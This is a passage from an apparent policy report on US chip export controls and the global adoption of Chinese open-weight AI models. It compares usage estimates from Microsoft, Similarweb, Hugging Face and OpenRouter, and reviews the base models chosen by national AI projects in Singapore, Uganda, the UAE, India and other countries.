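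None of the five motives depends on how many chips Brazil or Malaysia can buy. The controls on China, however, pushed DeepSeek and others to get more out of weaker chips, which helped make their models cheap. American chip policy may therefore have made Chinese models more appealing, but through the limits on China, which almost nobody in the debate over middle powers proposes to lift.

The supply of Chinese open-weight models may not last. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese regulators had asked companies whether foreigners should still be able to download their models freely. Kotasthane and colleagues expect gradual restrictions from about late 2028, such as a six-month delay before companies publish their best weights. Adopters would keep the copies they had but might have to wait longer for better ones.

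### Weights as raw material

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* notes that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build an advanced model from scratch. They will instead adapt open models to local languages and laws and build them into their own software.

On this view, the developer's norms have little influence on how a downloaded model behaves. The developer cannot monitor the model's use, alter the downloaded copy or withdraw it, and users can change its political tendencies through fine-tuning. A Brazilian ministry could take a model that avoids questions about Taiwan, train it on answers the ministry considers accurate, and decide what it should refuse. The ministry would have much less control over a closed American model.

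The argument assumes that the ministry's staff will notice the problem, which requires testing the model in Portuguese on subjects where they may not expect a slant. It also assumes that they have suitable training data, engineers and chips, and can retrain the model without damaging its other abilities. They would have to repeat much of this work for each new release. Most importantly, it assumes that they care enough to do it. A company that fine-tunes Qwen to handle insurance claims has no reason to spend money correcting the model's account of Chinese history, and someone who uses DeepSeek's own app cannot retrain the model. Experiments can show how well retraining works, but even a perfect method would make no difference to adopters who never use it.

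Opponents also say that a country gains influence when others adopt its models, whatever answers those models give. Just Security argues that the country whose models others build on will have lasting influence over security, technical standards and trust. Luong warns that American companies could lose the ability to set AI's standards and norms if they lose the world's users.

On one technical standard, Chinese companies have so far followed American ones. Willison queried Kimi with a tool made for any service that uses OpenAI's request format, and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page lists interfaces in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats. Software written for an American model can often switch to a Chinese one, and back again, with small changes. This helps Chinese companies win customers but makes it harder to keep them. A shared request format does not settle whether widespread use of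 Chinese models changes what people expect a model to refuse.

### The defence of chip limits

A supporter of chip limits can concede that they annoy middle powers and even drive a few towards Chinese models. The main aim is to restrict the computing power available to Chinese developers, and some spread of their models may be an acceptable trade-off. The United States has a large lead to protect. Among 2025 models, xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in training, more than thirty times the roughly 1.5 × 10²⁵ used for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, by Luong's figures.

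Limiting chip exports to third countries serves this aim because Chinese companies can use chips there. In a July 2026 statement that Kotasthane and colleagues quote, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of using advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand, probably to train its models. If he is right, Moonshot developed some of the world's best open-weight models with the help of chips in a country that then needed no American licence for them. Restricting that access would harm some Thai buyers, but it might also make future Chinese models less attractive to everyone.

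The two objections to the critics also strengthen the case for chip limits. If developers choose models on price, the limits cause little of the adoption of Chinese models, and lifting them would win back few users. If adopters can retrain the models they download, the adoption does less harm. A supporter of the limits could add that a developer can replace a model within months, as happened in Uganda, but the United States cannot undo the training of a powerful Chinese military system.

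A Just Security article argues that export controls can buy time and protect some sensitive military technologies, but can no longer determine who leads in AI. Chinese companies have continued to release better models despite the controls. Luong adds that the controls mainly restrict chips for training and do little about the data China gathers by using AI in its factories.

Nobody knows how short the lag behind American models would have been without the limits, so a short lag does not prove that the limits have failed. The lag also depends on more than chips. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3, and limits on hardware cannot prevent distillation. If the November 2026 rule works as its supporters hope, the lag that Raschka measures should lengthen over the next few Chinese releases, although better protection against distillation could have the same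 effect.

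## How widely Chinese models are used, and where

Published estimates of Chinese models' share of the world's AI use range from about 6 per cent to about half. In August 2025, Chinese services received about 6 per cent of visits to the main chatbot websites. A year later, Chinese models handled about half of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through a single account. Growth explains only part of the difference, since the Chinese share on OpenRouter was already about 16 per cent in August 2025.

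The two figures cover different users. The first includes people who use DeepSeek's website, and the second may include programmers whose software sends DeepSeek thousands of requests a night. Neither includes a bank that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines. Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing open-weight models, may record the download, but nobody counts what the bank does with the model afterwards.

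### Chatbot users

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) used usage data from many Windows computers to estimate DeepSeek's market share by country. Its estimates for the second half of 2025 were 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. It gave exact shares for only these four countries and placed the others in bands on a map. DeepSeek use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, low in North America and Europe, and minimal in Israel and South Korea.

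In the Financial Times article *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west*, Criddle (2026) reported Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's share in Ethiopia (18 per cent) and Zimbabwe (17 per cent). The Associated Press gave lower figures of about 11 to 14 per cent for several African countries. Criddle also listed the ten countries where DeepSeek's share was largest: China, Belarus, Cuba, Russia, Iran, Syria, Turkmenistan, Ethiopia, Zimbabwe and Eritrea. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which dominate the argument over chip limits, are not on that list. DeepSeek's share in each of them must therefore have been at or below Zimbabwe's 17 per cent.

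Misra, Wang and colleagues explain in *Measuring AI Diffusion* how Microsoft estimates the number of AI users in a country. Microsoft starts with Windows users who agree to share diagnostic data, leaves out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month, and calculates what proportion visited any of 19 AI services. It multiplies this proportion by an estimate of how many working-age people have a computer or tablet. To add phone users, it assumes that AI use divides between phones and computers in the same way as the country's other web traffic. Where unusually few people share their data, it blends the country's result with the world average.

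This method gives the share of people who use any AI at all. Microsoft has not explained how it calculates DeepSeek's market share from that figure, so it is unclear how it would count someone who uses both ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

The data are weakest for several of the countries where DeepSeek's market share appears highest. Misra and colleagues warn that they have limited data from Russia and Iran, and to some extent from China. They had too little traffic from Ethiopia and Eritrea to estimate AI use in either, so they gave both an East African average. The 19 services they count include DeepSeek and Alibaba's and Baidu's chatbots, but not Kimi or ByteDance's Doubao. If Microsoft used the same list to calculate DeepSeek's market share, its figure of 89 per cent for China excludes some of DeepSeek's main local competitors. Bright Simons of IMANI, a Ghanaian think tank, told Criddle that there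 was no "scientifically rigorous way" to tell whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead in Africa.

A large market share can also mean few users if few people use AI. Only 7.6 per cent of working-age Belarusians used AI in the first half of 2025, so if DeepSeek had 56 per cent of those users, it reached about 4 per cent of the working-age population. In the United Arab Emirates, where 64 per cent used AI by the end of that year, DeepSeek could have reached the same proportion with a market share below 7 per cent.

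Microsoft's later editions focus on overall AI use. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) found that 17.8 per cent of the world's working-age population used AI, but did not update DeepSeek's shares. The next edition came out on 21 September and covered 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reported that the share of working-age people using AI had risen to 18.8 per cent by the second quarter, but it gave no share for DeepSeek either.

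### Visits to chatbot websites

*U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, covers more Chinese services, including Kimi and Doubao, and follows them over time. It uses estimates from the web-traffic company Similarweb of visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese services. Monthly visits to the Chinese sites rose from 136 million in December 2024 to 763 million in February 2025, the month after DeepSeek released R1, and their share of all visits rose from 3 to 13 per cent.

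By August 2025 that share had fallen by about half, to roughly 6 per cent, as visits to Chinese sites declined and visits to American ones kept growing. Even this figure overstates the Chinese services' reach abroad, because the worldwide total includes visits from China, where they are far more popular than elsewhere.

The Chinese share rose from 2024 to 2025 in all 135 countries. It went from 0.4 to 4.4 per cent in the United States and from 5.1 to 35.3 per cent in Yemen. It exceeded 10 per cent in 30 countries, including 11 where it exceeded 20 per cent. In the other 105, at least nine in ten visits went to American sites. The 2025 figures are averages for January to August, so they include the brief surge after R1's release.

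The largest gains were in Russia and in parts of the Middle East, Africa and South America. Gains were five percentage points or less in Australia and in most countries in Europe, East Asia and South Asia. Chinese services tended to have a larger share in poorer countries, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between their share and income per person was −0.25, so income accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in share between countries.

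Similarweb's figures leave out phone apps, programming interfaces and downloaded models. These omissions are large. Programming interfaces brought in about 85 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Wang and Siler-Evans think their method probably understates Chinese use, because many Chinese models can be downloaded, while most leading American ones cannot. But they found a similar pattern in app data. By June 2025, people had installed DeepSeek's app about a tenth as often as ChatGPT's and Gemini's combined. Among ordinary chatbot users, American services were well ahead in mid-2025. The study ends that August, before most of the models now competing existed.

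### Downloads and derivative models

Chinese companies lead by a wide margin in downloads. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American models at 15.86 per cent. Hugging Face's spring 2026 report put the Chinese share at 41 per cent, according to Long in Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. The apparent rise may partly reflect differences in how the two studies assigned downloads to countries. For instance, individuals upload many models, and a study can leave these unassigned or exclude them from the total.

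In its summer report, published on 14 August 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Zhang (2026) reported these figures in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Three billion downloads in six months is about 190 every second, so most of them cannot come from people choosing Qwen for a new project. A company's servers may download the weights each time they restart, and programmers often set up automatic tests that download a model each time someone changes the code. A single project can generate thousands of downloads this way, and a popular tool that uses Qwen by default can generate millions.

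Alibaba has also released more than 460 models under the Qwen name, in many sizes. Tencent Technology (2026), summarising the same Hugging Face report, writes that models with fewer than a billion weights made up 83 per cent of all downloads of models whose size is known, while models with more than 100 billion made up 1 per cent. A small model can sort emails or search documents on an ordinary laptop, without any chip that US rules control. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, belongs to the 1 per cent, so download totals are a very poor measure of how many organisations run the most capable Chinese models.

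Derivative models are somewhat better evidence of adoption, because someone had to modify the original. TMTPost (2026), a Chinese business site, reports that Hugging Face counts more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen, far more than of Google's or Meta's models. The Qwen team says there are over 300,000. Many of these probably have no users beyond their makers, since 85.6 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times.

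A derivative can also hide where a model came from. Tencent Technology reports that most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones. Some were fine-tuned for new purposes, and others were only compressed or converted to run on particular chips. An organisation that downloads such a model from an American company may not realise it is using Chinese weights, and a count based on who uploaded the file would record the download as American.

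All these figures classify models by where their developers are based, so they don't show whether the people downloading the models are in Indonesia, Poland or China.

### Traffic through routing services

Services such as OpenRouter pass each request to the model that the customer or their software has selected. They record the tokens each model reads and writes, so their figures measure actual use better than download counts do. A study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30 per cent the following year, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*.

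The share has kept rising. In the week of 3 to 9 August 2026, Chinese models handled 34.25 trillion of OpenRouter's 69 trillion tokens, just under half. Zhang reports that it was the fifteenth week in a row that they had more traffic than American models. In mid-2026, the six most popular models on the service all came from Chinese companies, including Tencent, Xiaomi and DeepSeek. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh. Long writes that in June, open-weight models from all countries processed nearly a third of AI requests on Vercel, a platform that hosts web applications.

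OpenRouter's customers are not typical, however. Developers use a routing service to compare models and switch between them easily, so they are more likely than others to notice a cheaper one. A large company with a contract with OpenAI or Google sends its requests directly, so those requests don't appear in the data. OpenRouter's figures therefore probably exaggerate the Chinese share of the whole market, though nobody knows by how much.

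Counting tokens also gives cheap models a larger share than counting revenue would. If Chinese models produced half of all tokens at DeepSeek's peak price of $3.96 per million, and American models produced the other half at Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20, the Chinese companies would receive about a sixth of the revenue. Models that use many tokens per task, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, also gain a larger share of the traffic without completing more tasks.

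The clearest national figure is for the United States, where companies face no import limit on chips. Chinese models accounted for 60 per cent of the tokens that American businesses used on OpenRouter, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash have adopted Chinese models. Lindy AI, a startup that makes an AI assistant, said it cut the cost of running its product by 90 per cent when it moved from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek. By contrast, Chinese services averaged only 4.4 per cent of American visits to chatbot websites in 2025. Some of that gap reflects the later date of the OpenRouter figure, but it also suggests that a country's chatbot use is a poor guide to which models its software companies use.

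### Why the counts disagree

A bank in Nairobi might build a customer-service assistant on Qwen. If it downloads the weights once and runs them on its own servers, Hugging Face records one download, however many customers use the assistant. If its servers fetch a new copy whenever they start, the assistant may produce thousands of downloads. Neither Microsoft nor Similarweb would count the bank's customers, because those customers visit the bank's website, not Alibaba's. If the bank instead rents the model through OpenRouter, every answer adds to OpenRouter's token count, and the bank doesn't need to download anything.

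The largest gap in the evidence is use on private servers. Wang and Siler-Evans cite one count of Ollama installations, in which American and Chinese models were about equal. Ollama is a popular tool for running models on one's own computer, but it is only one of several, and an installation on a student's laptop counts as much as one that serves a whole hospital.

Apparently conflicting statements about Chinese models can both be true because the methods cover different users. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek lagged behind American models in adoption but was contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models worldwide, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Averaging the shares would not produce a better estimate. The visits are the best evidence about the general public, and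 the routed tokens are the best evidence about developers who compare models. No worldwide figure exists for institutions that run their own models.

### Use by country group

The table sorts the available figures by the three groups of the AI Diffusion Rule.

| Group | DeepSeek's market share, late 2025 (Microsoft) | Chinese services' share of website visits, January to August 2025 (Wang and Siler-Evans) | Chinese share of OpenRouter tokens, 2026 |
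|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Low in North America and Europe, minimal in South Korea | 4.4% in the United States; gains of 5 points or less in most of Europe and East Asia | 60% among US businesses (eWeek) |
| Tier 2 | Minimal in Israel; Turkmenistan among the ten highest | 35.3% in Yemen; gains of 5 points or less in most of South Asia, over 10 points in parts of the Middle East, Africa and South America | No national figures |
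| Sanctioned or embargoed (Tier 3) | China 89%, Belarus 56%, Cuba 49%, Russia 43%, Zimbabwe 17% | Gain of over 10 points in Russia | No national figures |

DeepSeek's share is highest in the third group, where American companies often restrict their services or don't offer them. These countries are not the middle powers in the dispute. Belarus and Russia faced a near-ban rather than a cap, so their use of DeepSeek doesn't show that caps push countries towards Chinese models.

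The Chinese share varied widely among the countries that did face a limit. Israel and Yemen were both in Tier 2, but the share was negligible in Israel and over a third in Yemen. South Asian countries were also in Tier 2, and most had shares similar to Europe's. A country's tier therefore predicts little about how many of its people use Chinese chatbots, although these figures alone don't rule out some effect from the limits.

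The gaps in the table matter most for the countries that face new restrictions. Microsoft's figures for DeepSeek's share end in December 2025 and the visit data end in August 2025, so neither can show whether people in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil have responded to the licence requirement of November 2026. No one has published national counts of downloads by users' location, or of models on private servers, for any of the five countries.

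Even complete figures on chatbot use would be weak evidence of which models ministries and banks run. People choose their own chatbots, usually free ones, and can easily switch. An institution's choice of model depends on its engineers and purchasing rules, and it may build the model into software whose users never learn the model's name. For example, a civil servant in Brasília could use ChatGPT all day at a ministry whose document search runs on Qwen, and the national chatbot figures would include only the ChatGPT use.

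## What national AI projects have built on

The best evidence of which models governments and nationally backed developers choose is in the engineers' technical papers and model cards, the documentation posted with a model's weights. These usually name the base model, whose weights the developers started from, and often the chips. Ministers' speeches show what a government wanted the public to think a project was for, but they can be wrong about the engineering.

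Most of the projects below have developers who publish in English and release their weights, so a ministry that runs a model on its own servers without announcing it would not be included. Journalists also have more reason to write about a national project that adopts Qwen than about one that stays with Llama, so news coverage probably overstates the share of projects built on Chinese models.

### Singapore and Indonesia

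The state-funded programme AI Singapore develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. The programme's own documents show that it added Alibaba's Qwen and kept using American models, although TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* presented the newest version as a change of supplier in November 2025.

SEA-LION already had more than one base model. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced two third-generation models, one adapted from Meta's Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. For the fourth generation, AI Singapore adapted Gemma 3 27B on Google Cloud's computing clusters with help from Google's staff, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. It also adapted Qwen3-32B with technical support from Alibaba Cloud. AI Singapore's list of models, *SEA-LION v4*, includes another adapted from Apertus,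 an open model from Swiss universities.

The reasons given for these choices are technical. Google DeepMind writes that Gemma offered image processing, a long context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once), broad language coverage and built-in support for operating other software. The case for Qwen was similar. Alibaba had trained the base model on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, and AI Singapore trained it further on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model* adds that the result handles Thai and Burmese script better and can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, which matters in a region where many small firms lack access to large groups of GPUs. Those firms are short of computing power, but Singapore faced neither a cap nor a licence requirement on chip imports at the time.

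AI Singapore again used two bases for version 4.5, which it released on 20 May 2026. Montalan (2026), a member of the team, names them as Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google. According to AI Singapore's model card for the larger version, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the engineers started from Qwen's weights and then distilled a much larger Qwen model into them. They did this by training the smaller model to reproduce the probabilities that the larger one assigned to each possible next token in a set of Southeast Asian examples. Apart from merging models, they did no other training. They warn that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and leave that work to whoever deploys it.

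Indonesia's best-known national model, Sahabat-AI, is built on Singapore's SEA-LION. Two Indonesian companies, the telecoms operator Indosat and the technology group GoTo, launched it in November 2024 to serve Indonesian and regional languages such as Javanese and Sundanese. They started from SEA-LION's versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, so the original weights were American. GoTo has also moved half of its infrastructure to Alibaba Cloud, according to Computer Weekly. Its use of both Chinese servers and American weights is some evidence against the idea that adopting one Chinese product leads to adopting the rest.

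### Uganda

Uganda's government partnered with Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, in 2023, and the two launched the Sunflower models in October 2025. Uganda's Ministry of ICT called Sunflower "a symbol of inclusion, independence, and national pride". But Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) write in *Sunflower* that they adapted two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3 on Nvidia H200 chips, with money from the US-based Hewlett Foundation and Canada's International Development Research Centre.

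The main stage of training took about eight hours on eight chips for the larger model and six hours on four chips for the smaller one. Most of the effort went into finding text. Many Ugandan languages have little writing online, so the team scanned out-of-print books and transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station.

Akera and colleagues then tested translation between English and 31 of these languages using chrF, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely a translation matches a human one, letter by letter. Unmodified Qwen 3 averaged 0.19 and Gemma 3 averaged 0.23, while the larger Sunflower model reached 0.40. Qwen scored slightly higher than Gemma on BLEU, another common measure. Neither base model translated these languages well, so their initial performance gave Sunbird little reason to prefer one over the other. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media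 and influence, attributes the choice of Qwen to its low cost and strong performance, but it infers this rather than quoting Sunbird.

The same paper also mentions the reverse case, a Chinese company building on an American model. Alibaba's research arm built SeaLLM, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on Meta's Llama 2, even though Alibaba has its own family of models.

Sunbird has continued to build on both Qwen and Gemma, although Munga describes its later use of Gemma as a switch. In 2026 it released previews of two models. *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B* handles speech as well as text, while *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B* is larger and meant mainly for translation and conversation. The Qwen version translates better, with average chrF scores of 0.56 for Luganda and 0.49 for Acholi, compared with 0.47 and 0.35 for the Gemma version on the same test set. The Gemma version is small enough for phones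 and can transcribe speech, which Munga notes is important where fewer people can read. Sunbird appears to choose a base model for each job, which supports Munga's broader point that African developers are not loyal to any one country's technology.

### Malaysia's Huawei announcement

On 19 May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI system that would run the Chinese model DeepSeek on Huawei's Ascend chips. Malaysia would be the first country outside China to use these chips on a national scale. Teo said that running such models on servers in Malaysia would strengthen the country's sovereignty over AI, and that Malaysians would manage the data, according to W.Media's *Malaysia caught in crosshairs of US*.

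Teo described the initial system as a cloud service run by the Malaysian company Skyvast on eight Ascend chips, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*. The larger plan was to deploy 3,000 Huawei AI servers by 2026.

Within a day, Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei without explaining why. The trade ministry then said the project was a private initiative, not part of any intergovernmental agreement or national technology programme, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025). A Huawei spokesman said the company had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and the government had not bought any, Malay Mail (2025) reported. That is hard to reconcile with the eight chips already running in Skyvast's cloud, unless Skyvast had borrowed them or obtained them through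 someone else. Free Malaysia Today wrote that it was unclear whether the project would go ahead as planned.

American pressure may explain the retraction. The US Commerce Department had just warned companies that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" might violate its export controls, though it later removed that phrase. In its statement, the Malaysian trade ministry stressed that the country would comply with export control laws, but no Malaysian official publicly gave American pressure as the reason for the retraction.

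The announcement had more influence in Washington than the project seems to have had in Malaysia. Fortune (2025) reported that, the day after the speech, David Sacks cited it to justify repealing the AI Diffusion Rule and said the repeal had come "just in time". The episode is weak support for the critics' prediction, even though it looks like the best match because a capped country had announced Chinese chips and a Chinese model together. The evidence for an actual purchase is poor, the only reason Teo is reported to have given was sovereignty, and Malaysian buyers did not yet need a licence for American chips.

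### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Emirates have trained models from scratch and also adapted a Chinese one. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, trained its Falcon models from scratch. It trained the largest, Falcon 180B, on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips in Amazon's cloud and released it in September 2023, two months before the American licence requirement for chip exports to the country took effect.

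Another Abu Dhabi institution, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), released K2 Think in September 2025. The model is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) report in *K2-Think* that they started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. They wanted a model of that size because it allowed quick experiments and suited both research and consumer computers. They chose Qwen2.5-32B because it was "not tuned for reasoning", so they could attribute improvements to their own methods.

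The first K2 Think was built on a Chinese base model, which its developers trained on long worked solutions and then on nearly 92,000 problems with answers that a computer could check. When someone asks K2 Think a question, a separate model drafts a plan, K2 Think writes three answers, and another model picks the best. The university ran the system on processors from the American company Cerebras at about 2,000 tokens per second, roughly ten times the speed of an ordinary cloud service.

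The university soon replaced the Chinese base. *K2-V2* (2025), a paper by its K2 Team, describes a model with 70 billion weights that the team trained from scratch on Nvidia H200s, using about 12 trillion tokens in the first and longest stage. The team's main stated reason was transparency, as it argued that developers of powerful models publish too little about their data and methods for others to study the models or adapt them reliably. The team released its training data along with the weights.

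In January 2026 the university moved K2 Think from Qwen to this new base. *K2 Think V2* (MBZUAI, 2026) describes the result as "100% sovereign". The launch announcement (MBZUAI, 2026), issued with Cerebras and the Emirati company G42, called it a milestone for the country's technological sovereignty. Sovereignty was now the main selling point, though it had not been a reason for choosing Qwen four months earlier.

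The new model still learned partly from Chinese ones. After the first stage of training, the K2 Team collected more than 250 million mathematical problems and had Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B write solutions to them. It added a dataset from Nvidia that contains solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and used two Qwen models to write examples of over a hundred styles of reasoning. The developers' statement that they used only data they had curated can be true, since they selected the data and controlled the process. But "sovereign" describes the model's weights better than its training data. A model trained from scratch can pick up habits from a Chinese model's writing, although mathematical solutions are less likely to pass on political habits than news or history would be.

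Saudi Arabia built its first large Arabic models mostly on American weights. The Saudi Data and AI Authority developed ALLaM by expanding the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 and training it further on Arabic and English text, aiming to add Arabic without losing the English model's abilities. It also trained a smaller version from scratch. Humain, a state-owned AI company, later took over ALLaM.

MBZUAI published K2-V2, a home-grown model, in December 2025, a month after Washington approved large chip exports to both countries. The approvals came too late to supply the chips for training on that scale, so the university must already have had access to H200s.

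### India and Brazil

India's government chose Sarvam AI in April 2025 to build a sovereign language model and gave it access to subsidised Nvidia H100s. A month later, Sarvam released a smaller model, Sarvam-M, adapted from Mistral Small, a French open-weight model. Some Indian commentators asked why a company with a sovereign mandate had started from foreign weights. In February 2026, Sarvam presented two models it had trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters. The aims were strong performance in Indian languages and national control of the technology.

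India was in Tier 2, but neither the 2023 licensing nor the November 2026 rule singled it out. Its best-known project has used both French weights and its own, on American chips. Kotasthane and colleagues recommend that India continue to avoid depending on either the American or the Chinese set of technologies, and build its own capacity in selected areas, such as applications, industrial data and field-specific fine-tuning. Under this approach, Indian developers could use Qwen where it is the best choice, provided they could replace it later.

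Brazil's federal AI plan, published in 2024, set aside about 23 billion reais over four years for projects including a large public supercomputer and models trained on Portuguese-language data. The government said it wanted technological autonomy and AI that reflects Brazil's language and culture. The plan doesn't show a choice between Llama and Qwen, so Brazil adds little to the comparison of base models. Brazil is more relevant to what happens next, because it now needs American licences for many of the chips that a public supercomputer would use.

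### Japan and South Korea

Some Japanese and South Korean developers used Chinese weights, even though their countries were in Tier 1 and they never had reason to fear a country cap. Fear of a cap was therefore not the only reason developers chose Chinese weights.

Japan has put public money into both a model adapted from Alibaba's Qwen and one trained from scratch. Its economy ministry subsidises computing power for AI developers through a programme called GENIAC. ABEJA, a Tokyo company in the programme, released a Japanese model in January 2025 that it had adapted from Qwen2.5-32B. ABEJA wanted a model that handled Japanese well and was small enough for businesses to run. The LLM-jp project, led by the National Institute of Informatics, trained a 172-billion-parameter model from scratch, mainly so that researchers could study an open model with good Japanese.

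In 2025 South Korea's government selected five teams to compete to build a national model, and expected them to train their own weights rather than use foreign ones. In January 2026 it eliminated the team led by Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because its model's image-processing component used weights from the Chinese model Qwen. Naver argued that the component was standard and that it had developed the core of the model itself. The case shows that a national project can include Chinese weights in one part of a larger system, even though they can't be identified from the model's name or its developer's nationality.

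### The choices compared

Officials and engineers tend to give different reasons. Officials in Malaysia, Uganda and the Emirates spoke of sovereignty or independence, while the engineers in Singapore and Abu Dhabi who adopted Qwen cited its languages, its size or its suitability for an experiment. Both accounts can be true, since a government may fund a project for prestige and let its staff choose the weights. But sovereignty better explains why a country wants its own model than why its engineers started from Qwen. No one in these cases publicly cited a shortage of American chips as the reason for choosing a Chinese model, although a developer that depends on American licences might prefer not to say so.

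Each entry in the table gives the documented or announced base model, and the last column identifies who gave the reason.

| Country | Chip access under US rules | Base model | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Tier 2; licence since November 2026 | SEA-LION: Llama and Gemma, later also Qwen and Apertus | Regional languages, image processing, use on laptops (developers and partners) |
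| Indonesia | Tier 2; licence since November 2026 | Sahabat-AI: SEA-LION's versions of Llama and Gemma | Indonesian and regional languages (companies) |
| Malaysia | Tier 2; licence since November 2026 | DeepSeek on Huawei chips announced; government later denied involvement | Sovereignty over AI and data (deputy minister) |
| United Arab Emirates | Licence since 2023; Tier 2; large approvals in 2025 | Falcon: from scratch. K2 Think: Qwen2.5, then the university's own K2-V2 | For Qwen, a base not tuned for reasoning (engineers); for K2-V2, transparency (engineers) and sovereignty (university) |
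| Saudi Arabia | Licence since 2023; Tier 2; large approvals in 2025 | ALLaM: Llama 2, plus a smaller version from scratch | Arabic without loss of English (engineers) |
| India | Tier 2; not covered by the 2023 or 2026 country licensing | Sarvam-M: Mistral Small. Later Sarvam models: from scratch | Indian languages and national control (company and government) |
| Brazil | Tier 2; licence since November 2026 | Plan for Portuguese-language models | Autonomy, language and culture (government) |
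| Uganda | Tier 2; not covered by the 2023 or 2026 country licensing | Sunflower: Qwen 3, later Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 | For the project, independence and national pride (ministry); for Gemma, phones and speech (Munga) |
| Japan | Tier 1 | ABEJA: Qwen2.5. LLM-jp: from scratch | Strong Japanese at moderate size (ABEJA); open research (LLM-jp) |
| South Korea | Tier 1 | National competition: own weights expected; Naver eliminated after using a Qwen component | Technological independence (government) |

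## Whether chip limits explain the choice of Chinese models

A chip shortage could lead a country to rent American AI or to adapt Chinese open-weight models. The choice depends on how severe the shortage is and what the country wanted the chips for.

A Brazilian bank that couldn't get any advanced chips could still rent a closed American model, because OpenAI or Anthropic supplies the computing power along with the model. Downloaded weights would be no use to the bank until it found somewhere to run them. It could also rent DeepSeek's model from DeepSeek, but Chinese companies have far less hardware for serving foreign customers. For a buyer like this, a chip shortage favours American services, the opposite of what critics of the chip limits predict.

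A chip shortage makes a developer who wants to build a national model more likely to start from someone else's weights, because training from scratch takes many more chips than adapting an existing model. The strongest open weights are Chinese. This effect may grow through a feedback loop Luong describes, in which wide adoption of Chinese models leads developers to improve them, and the improvements attract more adopters.

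If both effects are real, Chinese open-weight models should gain most from a moderate shortage, in which a country has enough chips to run and fine-tune a large model but too few to train one. A country with almost no chips would rent, and a country with plenty could train its own model. The cap in the AI Diffusion Rule, about 50,000 H100s per country, would therefore have helped Chinese models most if it had left countries with a moderate shortage.

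### What a capped country could have done

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 13 chips could hold the weights. But the chips also need memory for users' conversations, and they usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum is two servers, or 16 chips. At that rate, 50,000 H100s would hold about 3,100 copies.

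Each copy can serve many people at once. If a copy writes 1,000 tokens per second across all its users, a conservative assumption, 3,100 copies would write about 270 billion tokens a day. That is enough for 270 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, or roughly one a day for every person in Indonesia. AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, need many more tokens per task. If a programming job took a million tokens, the same chips could complete only 270,000 jobs a day.

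Smaller models need far less hardware. The Qwen models that Singapore and Abu Dhabi used have 32 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, a model of that size needs 64 gigabytes of memory and fits on one H100.

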